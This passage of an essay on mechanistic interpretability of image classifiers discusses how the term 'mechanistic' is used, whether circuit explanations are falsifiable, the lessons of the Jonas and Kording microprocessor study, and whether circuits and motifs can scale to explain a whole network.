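Whether feature visualisation counts as mechanistic interpretability depends partly on which of several meanings a writer gives the term. *Zoom In* uses "mechanistic" narrowly. Its list of contributions describes Olah's first work on circuits as a study of "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". In a 2022 note, Olah compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the network's weights correspond to the program and its units or directions to the program's variables.

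Geirhos and colleagues use the term more broadly, calling feature visualisation "a type of mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on the history of the word, distinguishes four uses. The narrow technical use covers research on a model's causal mechanisms, while the broad technical use covers any research on its internals. Of the two cultural uses, one covers work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through AI safety, and the other covers interpretability research in general.

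Feature visualisation is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it studies units inside the network. It is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if researchers combine it with evidence about how those units affect one another. It can also be called mechanistic in the cultural sense, since Olah helped develop both feature visualisation and circuit analysis.

The ambiguity can mislead readers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel state in the title of their nine-network study that scale alone doesn't improve "mechanistic interpretability". A reader who takes the term narrowly could conclude that circuits are no easier to find in larger networks, which the study didn't test.

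### Whether these explanations can fail

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition. One example was the assumption that units responding to a single class must be important, which their own training experiments had contradicted. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses precisely enough for an experiment to refute them.

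Olah and colleagues claimed that circuits are "very much falsifiable" because researchers can test them by editing weights. This is a good argument for the curve circuit, but if removing the inhibition between opposite orientations had no effect, a researcher might still attribute this to the small weights and keep the original explanation. Predicting the size of the effect in advance would make this harder.

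The reply is less convincing for the broader claim that networks consist of understandable features, because no single failure would refute that claim. Olah and colleagues say that units, "or in some cases, other directions", are typically understandable. When a unit has several unrelated meanings, a defender can say that the real features are directions nobody has found yet. If an autoencoder also returns confusing directions, the defender can blame its settings.

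Researchers could make a claim about an autoencoder's features easier to refute by setting the test method beforehand. For example, they could choose the autoencoder's settings, draw 200 features at random, and decide how accurately people must predict the features' activations, across their whole range, for the claim to pass. This would also answer the objection from Explainable Intelligent Systems, which accepts exploratory work as long as researchers don't present it as a test.

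*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) raises a harder problem. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles that engineers fully understand. The processor ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong*. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game from starting. A neuroscientist might have called these "*Donkey Kong* transistors", but each performs an elementary operation that isn't specific to the game. The activity of some transistors also varied with screen brightness, which had little to do with their function.

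Jonas and Kording's result is a reason for caution about ablation and tuning curves, which are also important evidence about vision networks. But interpretability researchers have an advantage, because an image classifier has no separate program. Training stores what the classifier learns in its weights, whereas a processor's transistors stay the same whichever program it runs, and the game is stored in memory. The evidence for the bed unit also included both its responses and the effect of removing it.

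Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the processor, but it was not enough to explain how the processor worked. An engineer understands the chip by grouping transistors into logic gates, and gates into larger parts such as adders. Circuits researchers who read a network's individual weights could also fail to explain the network if they don't find the right larger parts.

### From small circuits to the whole network

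Olah and colleagues acknowledge that claims about circuits cover much less than claims about a network's overall behaviour. They hope researchers can eventually break the larger claims down into smaller ones about circuits, which would serve as a foundation for the rest of the field.

Understanding a system's parts doesn't guarantee that we can predict its behaviour. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, each cell switches on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rule takes a minute to learn, but there is usually no way to predict the state of a random starting grid after a million steps without running the simulation.

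In an image classifier, the classes also compete for the highest score. Suppose a photograph scores 8 for Siberian husky and 9 for Eskimo dog, so the network answers "Eskimo dog". A researcher has found one circuit that accounts for 90% of the husky score and another that accounts for 80% of the Eskimo dog score. Although both percentages are high, each circuit accounts for 7.2 points, so together they predict a tie, and the reason for the network's answer lies in the parts the researcher left out.

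Olah and colleagues' best answer is that circuits share recurring patterns, which they call motifs, a term from systems biology. The dog-head circuit, for example, follows a motif called "unioning over cases". Someone who understands a motif can recognise it in other circuits without starting again. Olah and colleagues suggest that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits. Motifs could play the role that logic gates play in a processor. Knowing the recurring patterns in the Game of Life similarly makes many grids much easier to predict.

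So far, though, the case for motifs rests on examples, which don't show how much of InceptionV1 the motifs cover. Merging circuits tests more directly whether small explanations combine into larger ones. Żukowska and colleagues merged circuits for two classes at a time, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar. A stronger test would keep adding classes and check whether the merged circuit still confuses a husky with an Eskimo dog whenever the full network does.
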